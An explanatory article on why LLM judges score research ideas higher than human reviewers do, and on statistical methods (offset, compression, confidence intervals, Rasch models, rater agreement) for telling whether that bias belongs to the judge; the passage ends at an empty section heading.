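# Why LLM judges score ideas higher than people do, and how to tell whether the bias belongs to the judge

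## What does it mean for an LLM judge to score higher than people do?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) instructed to score or compare pieces of text, usually against written criteria. LLM judges are common in chatbot testing, and researchers now also use them on more open-ended work, such as research proposals, where expert reviewers are slow and expensive. When people and an LLM judge rate the same research ideas on the same scale, the judge's scores are often higher. The judge-human gap is the judge's score minus the human score for the same item.

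An LLM judge can score ideas higher than people do for more than one reason. It may score everything too high, or it may give higher scores than an expert would only to ideas from certain generation methods (a method can be a model, a prompting technique, a system of AI agents, or a person). If a judge is known to be always one point too high, its users can subtract the point, but if it is too high only for certain methods, they can't trust it to compare those methods.

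### Judges, rubrics and scales

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists scoring, selection, pairwise comparison and ranking among the tasks that LLM judges perform. Most studies of research ideas use scoring or pairwise comparison. In scoring, or pointwise judging, the model reads one item and returns a number. In pairwise judging, it reads two items and names the better one, and researchers then turn many verdicts into a win rate or a ranking. The order of the two items can affect the verdict, so Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ran every comparison twice with the order reversed and counted a win only when the same item won both times.

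Pointwise prompts usually have the parts listed in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025): a task description, the item to be scored, a rubric and, optionally, a reference answer with its score. The rubric defines what each score means. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, thousands of scientists rated hypotheses that LLMs had generated from the background of the scientists' own papers. On the nine-point novelty scale, 1 means that the hypothesis merely rephrases the background, 5 that it adds something new but expected, and 9 that it departs from the background by an unconventional line of reasoning. For feasibility, 1 means that nobody could measure the hypothesis's variables, and 9 that the reader can readily picture the experiment. Three LLM judges received the same rubric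 and scale as the scientists, so the two groups' scores can be compared.

A score's meaning depends on the rubric's wording. This rubric defines novelty relative to the background supplied, so a hypothesis could earn a 9 even if someone published it years ago. Another study might supply a list of related papers and have novelty judged against those. Scales can also differ within a study. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) has its judge score feasibility from 1 to 10 but novelty from 1 to 5. A one-point gap between the judge and people would cover a ninth of the feasibility range but a quarter of the novelty range, so the two raw gaps would not be comparable.

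### Why there is no answer key

When an LLM judge scores an untried research idea, there is no correct answer to check the score against, as there is when it marks arithmetic. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) describes novelty as the degree to which an idea departs from existing knowledge, and feasibility as whether someone could realistically carry it out within scientific and resource constraints. To settle whether an idea is novel, readers would need to know all the relevant literature and agree on how large a departure counts. A feasibility score is a forecast, and the survey points out that the most direct evidence on it comes from carrying out the idea, which is costly in every field and impossible in many.

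One experiment shows that the scores ideas receive before they are carried out are provisional. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers each executed a randomly assigned idea, written by either an expert or an LLM, and reviewers scored the results. From before execution to after, scores fell significantly more for the LLM ideas than for the human ones on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that overall scores dropped by 1.98 points for LLM ideas and 0.63 for human ones. On expected effectiveness, the LLM ideas led by 6.00 to 4.83 before execution and trailed by 4.13 to 4.78 afterward, though the ​final difference was not statistically significant. Novelty scores fell by 1.05 points for the LLM ideas and hardly changed for the human ones, even though a reader might be expected to judge novelty from the written idea alone.

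People gave the scores on both occasions, so the human ratings that researchers compare an LLM judge against are themselves fallible predictions. A positive judge-human gap shows that the judge is more favourable than a particular group of people, but not that the judge is wrong. If the ideas later disappoint, though, as these did, the more favourable rater was usually the worse forecaster.

### The parts of a score

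It helps to write a score as a sum. Suppose that rater *r*, who may be a person or a model, scores idea *i*, and that method *m* produced the idea. Then

$$X_{ir} = q_i + b_r + g_{rm} + e_{ir}$$

Here *q* is the idea's quality on the criterion being scored, and *b* is the rater's offset, which is how high or low this rater scores in general. The term *g* is the extra credit or penalty this rater gives to ideas from method *m*, beyond that offset. For an LLM rater, *g* is the judge-by-method interaction. The last term, *e*, is noise. By convention, each rater's *g* terms average zero across the methods in the study. Without some such rule, one could subtract a point from *b*, add it to every *g*, and describe the same data equally well.

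Now subtract the human score (*H*) from the judge's score (*J*) for the same idea:

$$X_{iJ} - X_{iH} = (b_J - b_H) + (g_{Jm} - g_{Hm}) + \text{noise}$$

Quality cancels out of the gap because the judge and the people rate the same idea. A method that produces better ideas raises both scores and leaves the gap unchanged, so a high score from a judge is not by itself evidence of bias. The cancellation fails if the judge and the people rate different batches of ideas, because any difference in quality between the batches then shows up in the gap. The human offset does not cancel, so a gap of one point may reflect a lenient judge or a strict panel of reviewers, and we can't tell which from the gap alone.

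"Evaluator-intrinsic bias" is not a settled term. The most useful definition is based on what a study would have to observe, which is a gap between the judge's scores and people's that persists when the generation methods, the tasks and the judge's instructions (within reason) all change. In the equation, the difference in offsets stays roughly the same size and the *g* terms stay small. The alternative is a gap that the generation method produces, which is large for ideas from one source and small, absent or negative for ideas from another. In that case, the *g* terms account for most of the gap. Self-preference, a model's tendency to score text from itself or its own model family higher than quality explains, is a special case of this alternative.

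A study with only one generation method cannot distinguish general leniency from a preference for that method's output. If every idea came from the same LLM and the judge scored them 1.5 points higher than the experts did, the judge might score all ideas that much higher, or it might only favor that LLM's prose. Separating these explanations requires the same judge to score ideas from at least two methods. A convincing study also needs further controls, which a later section describes.

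Adding more LLM judges does not remove the need for people either. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar equation for benchmark scores, but measures each judge's offset from the average of a panel of LLM judges. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, these offsets leave out any bias that the whole panel shares. If five judges all scored exactly one point above human experts, their offsets would all be zero. The equation also has no separate term for interactions, so the residual includes them along with the noise.

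The many-facet Rasch model, used in psychometrics to study measurement in exams and surveys, is closely related to the score equation. It describes the odds that a rater gives one category rather than the category just below, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to human and LLM raters of summaries. The offset appears in the model with its sign reversed, as severity, which is how strict a rater is after allowing for the quality of what was rated. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the same family of models to hate speech ratings and found that LLMs differed systematically from people in severity and in how they used the rating scale. Researchers usually give each rater a single severity for everything rated. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that this may be unrealistic when a rater's bias varies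 with the subject, which is the variation that the *g* term represents.

Li and colleagues use "scoring bias" to mean shifts in a judge's scores when someone changes the prompt, for example by reversing the order of the rubric. A judge could have no scoring bias in this sense and still score two points higher than every human reviewer.

### Offset, compression and different rankings

A rater's leniency often differs between weak and strong ideas, but the score equation assumes it is the same for both. A made-up example shows why this matters. Human reviewers give five ideas the scores 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and three judges score the same ideas. The gap is in brackets.

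| Idea | Humans | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 (+2) | 4.5 (+2.5) | 4 (+2) |
| 2 | 3 | 5 (+2) | 4.75 (+1.75) | 2 (−1) |
| 3 | 4 | 6 (+2) | 5 (+1) | 5 (+1) |
| 4 | 5 | 7 (+2) | 5.25 (+0.25) | 3 (−2) |
| 5 | 6 | 8 (+2) | 5.5 (−0.5) | 6 (0) |
| Average | 4 | 6 (+2) | 5 (+1) | 4 (0) |
| Correlation with humans | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Judge A has a pure offset, scoring every idea two points higher than people do. Judge B shows compression, which means it uses a narrower part of the scale than people do. It gives each idea 4 plus a quarter of the human score, which raises the weakest idea by 2.5 points and lowers the strongest by half a point. Judge C ranks the ideas differently from people, placing their weakest idea third and their second-best idea fourth, but the average gap between its scores and theirs is zero.

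No single number distinguishes all three judges. A and B both correlate perfectly with people's scores, although neither gives the same scores. C looks best by average gap, even though it is the only one that would choose the wrong ideas. Even together, the gap and the correlation would make B look like a judge with a mild one-point offset, when it scores weak ideas higher than people do and strong ideas lower.

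Judge B's average gap also depends on which ideas are in the sample. If the study had included only ideas 1 and 2, the average would have been about +2.1, and B would have looked as lenient as A. With only ideas 4 and 5, it would have been about −0.1, and B would have looked well calibrated. Judge A's average gap is +2 in both cases. Two studies can therefore report very different gaps for the same judge and both be right, if one used rough first drafts and the other used ideas that had already passed a selection.

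Worse, compression can look like a judge-by-method interaction. Suppose one method produced ideas 1 and 2 and another produced ideas 4 and 5. Judge B then seems to favour the first method by more than two points, even though it applied the same rule to every idea regardless of source. Showing that a judge favours one method requires comparing ideas from the two methods that people rated about equally.

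LLM raters are known to compress scores toward the middle of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement, though it covers clock drawings rather than research ideas. Models scored the drawings, which are used to screen for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5, with about 100 drawings at each score level. All three model families scored the worst drawings too high and the best too low. GPT-5 still did this after being shown thirty scored examples covering the whole scale. Yet its scores were within one point of the reference score on 92% of drawings, so someone reading only the summary figures would have seen little wrong.

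The evidence on research ideas points the same way but is less clear. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that the LLMs it tested had a strong bias against the verdict "not novel". On its own, that could be leniency or compression, which look alike at the bottom of the scale and differ only at the top. Bao and colleagues found that their three judges' scores bunched in the upper middle of a nine-point scale. Explicitly telling the judges to use 1s and 9s where deserved raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points. A judge whose scores cluster around 7 will overrate most ideas and underrate only the few that people score higher than that, so over an ordinary sample its compression looks much like a general offset. The same judges' scores correlated with the scientists' at no more than 0.35 on any criterion, so they also had much in common with Judge C.

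A real judge with a large offset will also compress scores near the top, because the scale has a maximum. On a nine-point scale, Judge A cannot add two points to an idea that people score at 8.

### When a gap changes the winner

Most people who use an LLM judge care more about which method produces better ideas than about the scores themselves. A constant offset doesn't change that comparison. Suppose experts give an average of 5.0 to ideas written by people and 4.5 to ideas from an LLM. A judge that scores everything two points too high gives them 7.0 and 6.5, so the human ideas still lead by half a point. Pairwise judging removes the offset, because a bonus that goes to both ideas can't change which one scores higher. Compression like Judge B's also keeps the averages in order, but it would shrink the half-point lead to an eighth of a point, which a little noise can reverse.

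If the judge instead scores the human ideas two points too high and the LLM ideas three points too high, it gives them 7.0 and 7.5, and the LLM wins. The average gap is 2.5 points, close to what it was before, but the one-point difference between the gaps produces a false winner. Pairwise judging doesn't prevent this error, because only the LLM ideas get the extra point.

LLM judges can rank the same models in different orders. Zhu and colleagues had five models judge one another's answers to a set of chat questions on a scale from 1 to 10. When GPT-5.2 was the judge, its own answers averaged 8.67 and Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 8.20. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, GPT-5.2's answers averaged 8.49 and Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 8.68. Neither an offset nor compression can reverse an order. Across the five judges, three different models took first place. The judges cannot all be right, but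 the comparison included no human ratings, so it cannot show which were mistaken.

Han and Kim had five LLM judges re-judge 4,000 comparisons between nine chat systems that people had already voted on. The agreement between each judge's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-6 Luna had the lowest agreement, and it strongly favoured Anthropic's systems relative to the human voters. It agreed with the voters on seven of the 14 pairs of systems where its verdict was statistically significant and they had a clear preference. For research ideas, *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found that LLM judges favoured research questions written by GPT-5.5 and blinded experts did not.

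## How is the gap between judge and human scores measured?

The judge-human gap is essentially the judge's score minus the human score, but the difference is useful only if the two scores are comparable and the sample includes enough independent ideas and raters.

### Collecting comparable scores

The judge and the human raters need to score the same items with the same rubric on the same scale. If the raters use their own definitions of novelty while the judge follows a written one, the gap partly measures the difference in definitions. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three human raters avoided this problem by scoring a random sample of submissions with the LLM judge's rubrics. Random sampling also matters because a gap measured on hand-picked ideas may not hold for the rest.

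Reviewers should also not know where an idea came from. If they know that an LLM wrote it, they may mark it down, and the judge will then look lenient toward LLM ideas even if it treats all ideas alike. The judge's prompt should likewise leave out the name of the generation method. Reviewers should not see the judge's score either, because they may move their own scores toward it and shrink the gap.

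*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) provides a small worked example. A version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered 100 questions three times, with a different amount of randomness each time. The questions covered factual knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored each of the 300 answers from 0 to 100 without seeing the generation settings or the LLM judges' scores. The judges, two small open-weight models called LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored every answer three times on the same scale.

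The scored items are short answers rather than research ideas, and both judges are much weaker than current models, so the results illustrate the method better than they predict how a modern judge would score a proposal. Another weakness in the design is that Tiwari describes a detailed rubric for the judges, with anchors for each 20-point band, but none for the annotators.

### The average gap and its interval

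When several people score an idea, researchers usually take their average as the human score, and they average repeated scores from the judge in the same way. That leaves one judge score and one human score for each of *n* ideas. If *d* is the judge-human gap for an idea, the mean signed gap and its approximate 95% confidence interval are

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad \bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

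where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences.

Many studies find the interval by bootstrapping instead. They draw *n* items at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and recompute the mean gap. After doing this thousands of times, they take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. *M-GATE* (2026), which presents a multilingual benchmark, bootstraps its judge-human correlations and also reports the mean gap between a panel of three LLM judges and a panel of three people. With 5,000 resamples, Tiwari found that LLaMA-3-8B scored answers an average of 23.04 points higher than people did (95% interval 20.30 to 25.72), almost a quarter of the scale, and Qwen2.5-7B scored them 9.54 points higher (7.04 to 12.00).

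A paper has to state whether it subtracts the human score from the LLM's or the reverse, because the order determines the sign of the gap. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) compares an LLM's relevance scores for search results with people's. It reports a bias of about 0.28 and says that the LLM scored higher, but calls this a "small negative bias". Its range for individual differences, −2.1 to 1.62, is centred below zero, so the subtraction was probably human minus LLM.

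The average gap can be estimated precisely even when individual gaps vary widely. To show this variation, Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, recommend limits of agreement, the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, which should contain about 95% of individual gaps. The width of Tiwari's interval for LLaMA implies a standard deviation of about 24 points, so the limits of agreement run from roughly −24 to +70. Subtracting 23 points from every LLaMA score would correct the average, but about a fifth of the scores would still differ from the human scores by more than 30 points.

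To compare gaps across scales, researchers divide the mean gap by a standard deviation, which gives a standardised effect. If they use the standard deviation of the differences, the effect is about 0.96 for LLaMA and 0.44 for Qwen. This makes an erratic judge look less biased, because scatter in the differences enlarges the denominator. The usual alternative is the standard deviation of the human scores, but it shrinks when the ideas in a sample are of similar quality, which makes the same gap look larger. The raw gap should appear alongside either version.

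### Ratings and ideas that are not independent

The formula for the interval assumes that the differences are independent, but they seldom are in studies of research ideas. Nine people scoring 300 answers produce 2,700 ratings, but nine ratings of one answer carry no information about the other 299. Treating all 2,700 as separate differences would make the interval much too narrow. Averaging the ratings of each answer first, as Tiwari did, avoids this.

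Averaging over many ideas does not remove the error that comes from the choice of reviewers. If the same three reviewers score every idea, their strictness affects every difference between the judge's scores and theirs. If severity among reviewers in a field has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average of three reviewers has a standard error of about 0.46 points from this source alone, and adding more ideas never reduces it. The usual confidence interval therefore describes only the gap between the judge and those three reviewers. To estimate the gap for reviewers in general, an analyst needs more reviewers and a model that treats both ideas and reviewers as samples (a crossed random-effects model).

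Ideas on one topic may also share a gap, since a judge can be generous in one area and strict in another. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) found something like this in search: the average gap between GPT-4o's relevance scores and people's was larger for queries in dense clusters of similar queries than for isolated ones. The tenth idea from a topic then adds less information than the first. The design effect is the factor by which this grouping increases the variance of the mean gap:

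$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,\rho_d$$

Here *m* is the number of ideas per topic, and $\rho_d$ is the intraclass correlation of the differences, the share of their variance that lies between topics. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the formula to paired differences on exam questions grouped by subject. Using differences matters because topics can differ greatly in idea quality without differing in the gap. With 200 ideas spread evenly over 10 topics and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The study is as precise as one with 69 independent ideas, and its interval should be 1.7 times as wide as one that ignores the grouping. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that standard errors that ignore grouping can be too small by a factor of three or more.

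Tiwari's bootstrap resampled answers individually, although each question had three. In the worst case, all three answers to a question would have the same gap, and the design effect would be 3. The intervals would then be roughly 18 to 28 for LLaMA and 5 to 14 for Qwen. Neither interval includes zero, so the finding that both judges scored higher than these annotators still holds.

The usual remedies are to redraw whole topics in the bootstrap or to use cluster-robust standard errors, which account for the grouping with a formula. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) explains that both understate the uncertainty when there are few clusters (here, topics), and that even the corrected versions rely on the clusters that happen to be in the sample. A study with five topics has this problem whether it has fifty ideas or hundreds. For small evaluations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM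 Evals* (2025) proposes a Bayesian model that includes the grouping.

### What the agreement statistics detect

Papers often validate an LLM judge with a correlation. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected correlations between judge and expert scores from 13 studies and found a median of 0.69 and a range of 0.40 to 0.94. These figures don't show whether a judge was lenient. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how closely their rankings match. Adding ten points to every judge score changes neither, as the last column below shows for Tiwari's two judges.

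| Statistic | LLaMA-3-8B (95% interval) | Qwen2.5-7B (95% interval) | Effect of adding 10 points to every judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed gap | +23.04 (20.30 to 25.72) | +9.54 (7.04 to 12.00) | Rises by 10 |
| Mean absolute error | 27.71 (25.67 to 29.89) | 18.64 (16.96 to 20.45) | Changes by at most 10 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.275 (0.145 to 0.405) | 0.340 (0.178 to 0.491) | None |
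| Spearman correlation | 0.258 (0.145 to 0.367) | 0.303 (0.194 to 0.405) | None |

Relying on correlation can hide large differences in how high judges score. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 LLM judges scored Brazilian students' essays from 0 to 1000. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by as much as 219 points.

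Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the difference between judge and human scores, ignoring its sign. It reflects an offset but not the direction, so a judge that is always ten points too high has the same MAE as one that is always ten points too low. MAE is the average amount of over-scoring plus the average amount of under-scoring, and the signed gap is the first minus the second, so both amounts can be calculated from the two measures. For LLaMA, over-scoring averages 25.4 points and under-scoring 2.3, so over-scoring makes up 92% of its error. For Qwen, over-scoring makes up 76%.

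Tiwari reports only the MAE and Pearson correlation for each type of question. LLaMA's MAE was 35.95 on mathematics and 24.64 on instruction following, but without signed gaps we can't tell whether it was more lenient on mathematics or more erratic.

A different kind of intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures agreement between raters. It divides the variance between items by the total variance of the scores. The consistency version leaves out differences between the raters' averages, while the absolute-agreement version counts them as error. In the five-idea example, Judge A's constant two-point offset leaves its consistency ICC with people at 1 but lowers its absolute-agreement ICC to 0.56. A judge that scored two points below people would lower it just as much, and a difference in spread can lower it too. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap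 Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.60 and an ICC of 0.51 between people's and LLM judges' ratings of how guarded chatbots' answers were. Those two numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether the judges' scores were too high, too low or differently spread.

Researchers also use the ICC to check the human scores. *BenGER* (2026), which tests LLMs on German legal reasoning, reports separate values for a single reviewer and for the reviewers' average, and treats them as the ceiling for a judge. The average of Tiwari's nine annotators had an ICC of 0.996. Pairs of those annotators correlated at 0.967 on average, while pairs of trained raters in Sunkavalli's English essay data correlated at only 0.62 to 0.77. Taken at face value, Tiwari's figures mean that noise in the human scores cannot explain the judges' low correlations.

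Noise in the judges' scores cannot explain their gaps from the human scores either. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. LLaMA's scores were more repeatable than Qwen's but further from the human scores.

All of these correlations depend on the range of quality in the sample. The study of guardedness chose its 300 rated answers to spread out the judges' scores, which it cautions raises agreement. A narrow range lowers agreement, and *M-GATE* treats agreement within narrow bands of similar scores as uninformative.

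Judges sometimes decline to score an item, so the gap covers only the items they scored. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, recommend that papers report how many items the judge scored and include the confusion matrix, a table of how often each human score coincided with each judge score. On a short scale, readers can see both an offset and compression directly in this table.

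### Looking for compression

Researchers can plot the gap between judge and human scores against each idea's quality. A flat line suggests a constant offset, and a downward slope suggests that the judge compresses the scale, since compression makes the gap fall as quality rises. Nobody can observe quality directly, so researchers tend to use the human score instead, but noise in that score can produce a slope by itself.

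Suppose that 100 ideas all deserve a 5, but reviewers' errors spread the human scores from 4 to 6. The judge's scores also contain random errors, but they average 5 on any large group of these ideas. The average gap (judge score minus human score) is then −1 among the ideas that reviewers gave a 6 and +1 among those they gave a 4. A plot of the gap against the human score slopes downward, even though there are no weak ideas for the judge to raise or strong ones to lower. The slope appears because the gap is calculated from the human score, so any error in that score affects both axes.

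Bland and Altman worked out the size of this effect for two ways of measuring blood pressure. If two methods have equal spread and correlate at *r*, the correlation between their difference (new minus standard) and the standard measurement is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

Their two methods correlated at 0.83, for which the formula gives −0.29. LLM judges and people often agree much less. The highest correlation Bao and colleagues found for any judge and criterion was 0.35, for which the formula gives −0.57. At that level of agreement, a judge would appear to compress scores strongly even if its scores were as spread out as people's.

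Grouping items by the judge's score can create the illusion that people's scores are compressed, rather than the judge's. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) grouped items this way and found that people's scores were higher than the judge's at the low end and slightly lower at the high end. Grouping the same items by human score might have made the judge's scores look compressed instead.

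Bland and Altman's solution is to plot the gap against the average of the two scores, which shows no trend when the spreads are equal. But Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues (2022), in *The Bland-Altman method should not be used*, show that this can hide compression if one method is much noisier than the other. They simulated a precise method and a noisy one that shrank true differences to 75% of their size. Plotting the gap against the average gave an estimate of 99%, or almost no compression, because noise had widened the second method's scores about as much as compression had narrowed them. Plotting it against the precise method's scores gave 79%, with an interval from 67% to 91%. If an LLM judge's scores are both compressed and noisy, plotting against the average could hide the compression in the same way.

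Taffé and colleagues recommend plotting against the reference when the variance of the true values is at least 100 times the variance of the reference's errors. Tiwari's nine-person averages qualify, since their ICC of 0.996 implies a ratio of about 250. Most panels would not qualify; for example, if two trained raters correlate at 0.77, the ratio for their average is under 7.

A second human score helps when human scores are noisy. Sunkavalli sorted essays by one rater's score and measured the gap between the judges' scores and another rater's. The first rater's errors affect how the essays are grouped but not the second rater's scores, so they can't create a false trend in the gap across groups. The Brazilian essays had only one human score each, and there the judges seemed to compress the range heavily, scoring the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest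 fifth 216 points below it. On four sets of English essays with two raters each, the stricter check confirmed compression in two sets, found none in the third and found the opposite pattern in the fourth. Compression is therefore real in some settings, but a plot against a single human score is weak evidence for it.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Differences between averages treat every step on the scale as equal, and they are hard to interpret when raters have scored different ideas. The many-facet Rasch model relaxes both conditions. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* uses this form for ratings of news summaries on a scale from 1 to 5:

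$$\log\frac{P(X_{ird}=c+1)}{P(X_{ird}=c)} = \theta_i-\rho_r-\delta_d-\tau_c$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater *r* gives item *i* the category *c* + 1 rather than *c* on dimension *d*. On the right, θ is the item's quality and ρ is the rater's severity. The dimension's difficulty, δ, is included because high marks may be rarer for some dimensions, such as novelty, than for others, such as clarity. The threshold τ is the difficulty of the step from *c* to *c* + 1. If θ is 1.5, ρ is 0.5, δ is 0.4 and τ is 0.6, the log-odds are zero and the two categories are equally likely. If the rater is one unit stricter, the log-odds are −1, so the odds of the higher category fall to about 0.37 to 1.

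The model can separate a reviewer's severity from the quality of the ideas they happened to receive. If one reviewer gets the weak ideas and another gets the strong ones, the first will look stricter because their average score is lower. The model can correct for this by estimating quality and severity together, as long as enough ideas have raters in common. It also works better near the top of the scale, where the maximum score forces a lenient judge's gap in points to shrink, but its severity in log-odds can stay the same.

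The Rasch model adds less when every rater scores every item. Sunkavalli's judges ranked in the same order of severity under the Rasch model and under plain averages. In such a study, the mean gap is easier to understand than a Rasch estimate because it is in points.

The model also predicts a score for every rating, and the differences between predicted and actual scores can show where raters struggle. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, eight people and 17 open-weight LLMs all rated 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37. Their "residual hardness", the average size of the prediction errors for each summary on each dimension, correlated at only 0.145. For consistency (whether the source article supports the summary), 75% of the summaries were hard for the LLMs and 51% for people. For coherence,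 the figures were 35% and 57%. When only the human experts and the larger LLMs were compared, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the one for hardness stayed at 0.09. So agreement about which items are good is weak evidence that a judge will be reliable on the same items as people.

The standard model makes strong assumptions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* points out that it treats all raters as equally consistent, an assumption that more general versions drop. In the form above, it also assumes that all raters share the same thresholds. A judge that compresses the scale violates this second assumption, so its compression shows up as poor fit rather than as severity.

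### Putting people and models on one scale

Severity has no natural zero. Adding one unit to every item's quality and to every rater's severity leaves all the predictions unchanged, so analysts have to choose a zero. Their choice determines whether the results can show a gap between people and LLMs.

The simplest approach is to fit all the raters, human and machine, in one model. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) did this with three human raters, an older machine-learning scorer and GPT-4, after all five had scored the same science teachers' written answers. GPT-4 was the most lenient and the older scorer the strictest. In the paper's results, higher "severity" values mean more lenient scoring, the reverse of the equation above, so studies can't be compared without checking the sign.

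Another approach is to place the LLMs on a scale set by human ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol used human ratings alone to estimate how hateful each comment was and how difficult each survey question was. They held those values fixed and estimated only the LLMs' severities and the category thresholds. All nine LLMs in their main analysis were less severe than the median person. Higher scores on this scale mean more hateful, so a less severe rater judges comments more harshly. Sunkavalli instead included the pooled human score as a rater and set its severity to zero, so each judge's severity is its distance from people.

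When people and LLMs are fitted in separate models, the gap between them can't be measured unless something links the models. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted its two groups separately and centred the severities on zero in each, so comparing the two sets of severities doesn't give the judge-human gap. Like the panel averages of Zhu and colleagues, this centring hides any leniency that all the LLMs share. That leniency ends up in the thresholds, mixed with differences in how the groups use the categories. The study's own comparison is little affected, because a correlation doesn't depend on where zero is. Fitting all the raters together raised the correlation for hardness only from 0.145 to 0.170.

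Analysts can link separately fitted models by shifting one scale until a shared element has the same value on both. Sachdeva and Boudol used a question about sentiment to link the human scale to one built from LLM ratings alone. This made the spacing of the other questions comparable, but it assumes that people and LLMs treat the sentiment question alike, and the shift removes any general leniency that affects that question. For research ideas, a stronger link is a set of ideas scored by both groups, with all the scores analysed in one model. This model gives each idea a single quality value for both groups, so if judges and reviewers value different things, the disagreement appears as misfit and cannot be detected from the severities alone.

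## How good a reference are the human ratings?

The gap between an LLM judge's scores and people's depends as much on the human scores as on the judge's. Noise in the human scores weakens correlations but doesn't consistently make the judge look lenient. Strictness or a preference shared by the whole panel directly changes the gap.

### How much experts agree

The largest measurement of agreement comes from peer review of papers rather than ideas. Bao and colleagues collected reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. They took pairs of papers from the same conference, noted which one had the higher score from one set of reviewers, and checked whether other reviewers preferred the same paper. Leaving out ties, the reviewers agreed 61.0% of the time, where chance would give 50%. If scores are roughly normally distributed and two reviewers of the same paper correlate at *r*, then

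$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

so 61% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. The two papers in a pair had different reviewers, so some of the disagreement comes from strict and lenient people rather than from different opinions of the papers.

Experts seem to agree even less about ideas that nobody has carried out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 79 researchers in natural language processing review ideas from experts and an LLM. They split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and tested whether the other half sorted those ideas the same way. Agreement was 56.1%, compared with 66.0% on the same measure for papers at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for papers on language models at ICLR 2024, two machine learning conferences. Si and colleagues suggest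 that agreement was lower because the reviewers had no experimental results to go on. That is a likelier cause than unclear criteria, because the reviewers had detailed explanations of each criterion.

Two later papers reanalysed 98 of these ideas. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reports that pairs of reviewers gave the same novelty score 19.6% of the time and came within one point 49.1% of the time, on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with roughly 15% and 44% for unrelated scores with the same spread. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) split each idea's reviewers into two halves and found that the halves' scores had a correlation of 0.26 for novelty and 0.12 for feasibility. A full set of reviewers is more reliable than half a set, and the standard adjustment for this raises the novelty correlation to 0.42 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.61). Most of the ideas had only two reviews, so their average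 score only weakly predicts the score another panel would have given.

Noise matters less when a study compares methods rather than single ideas. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 experts cast over 6,000 votes on pairs of LLM-generated ideas. When several experts judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. Yet rankings based on a random half of the experts had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking. Thousands of votes can average out individual errors, but not a preference that most of the experts share.

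Some studies report much higher agreement, usually under special conditions. *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (2024) found a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) when two authors of a paper rated ideas that LLMs had generated from it. Co-authors share much of the relevant knowledge and perhaps a view of where their work should go next. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), two experts reached 0.77 on originality, but across only 15 comparisons.

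Raters can also learn to agree. For *LitPivot* (2026), two of the paper's authors rated how well ideas were grounded in the literature. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which has the same endpoints as kappa), rose from 0.39 to 0.80 after three rounds of discussion that took about 140 minutes. The discussion gave the two raters a common standard, but an expert who didn't take part might still score the ideas quite differently.

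### Similarity, time and expertise

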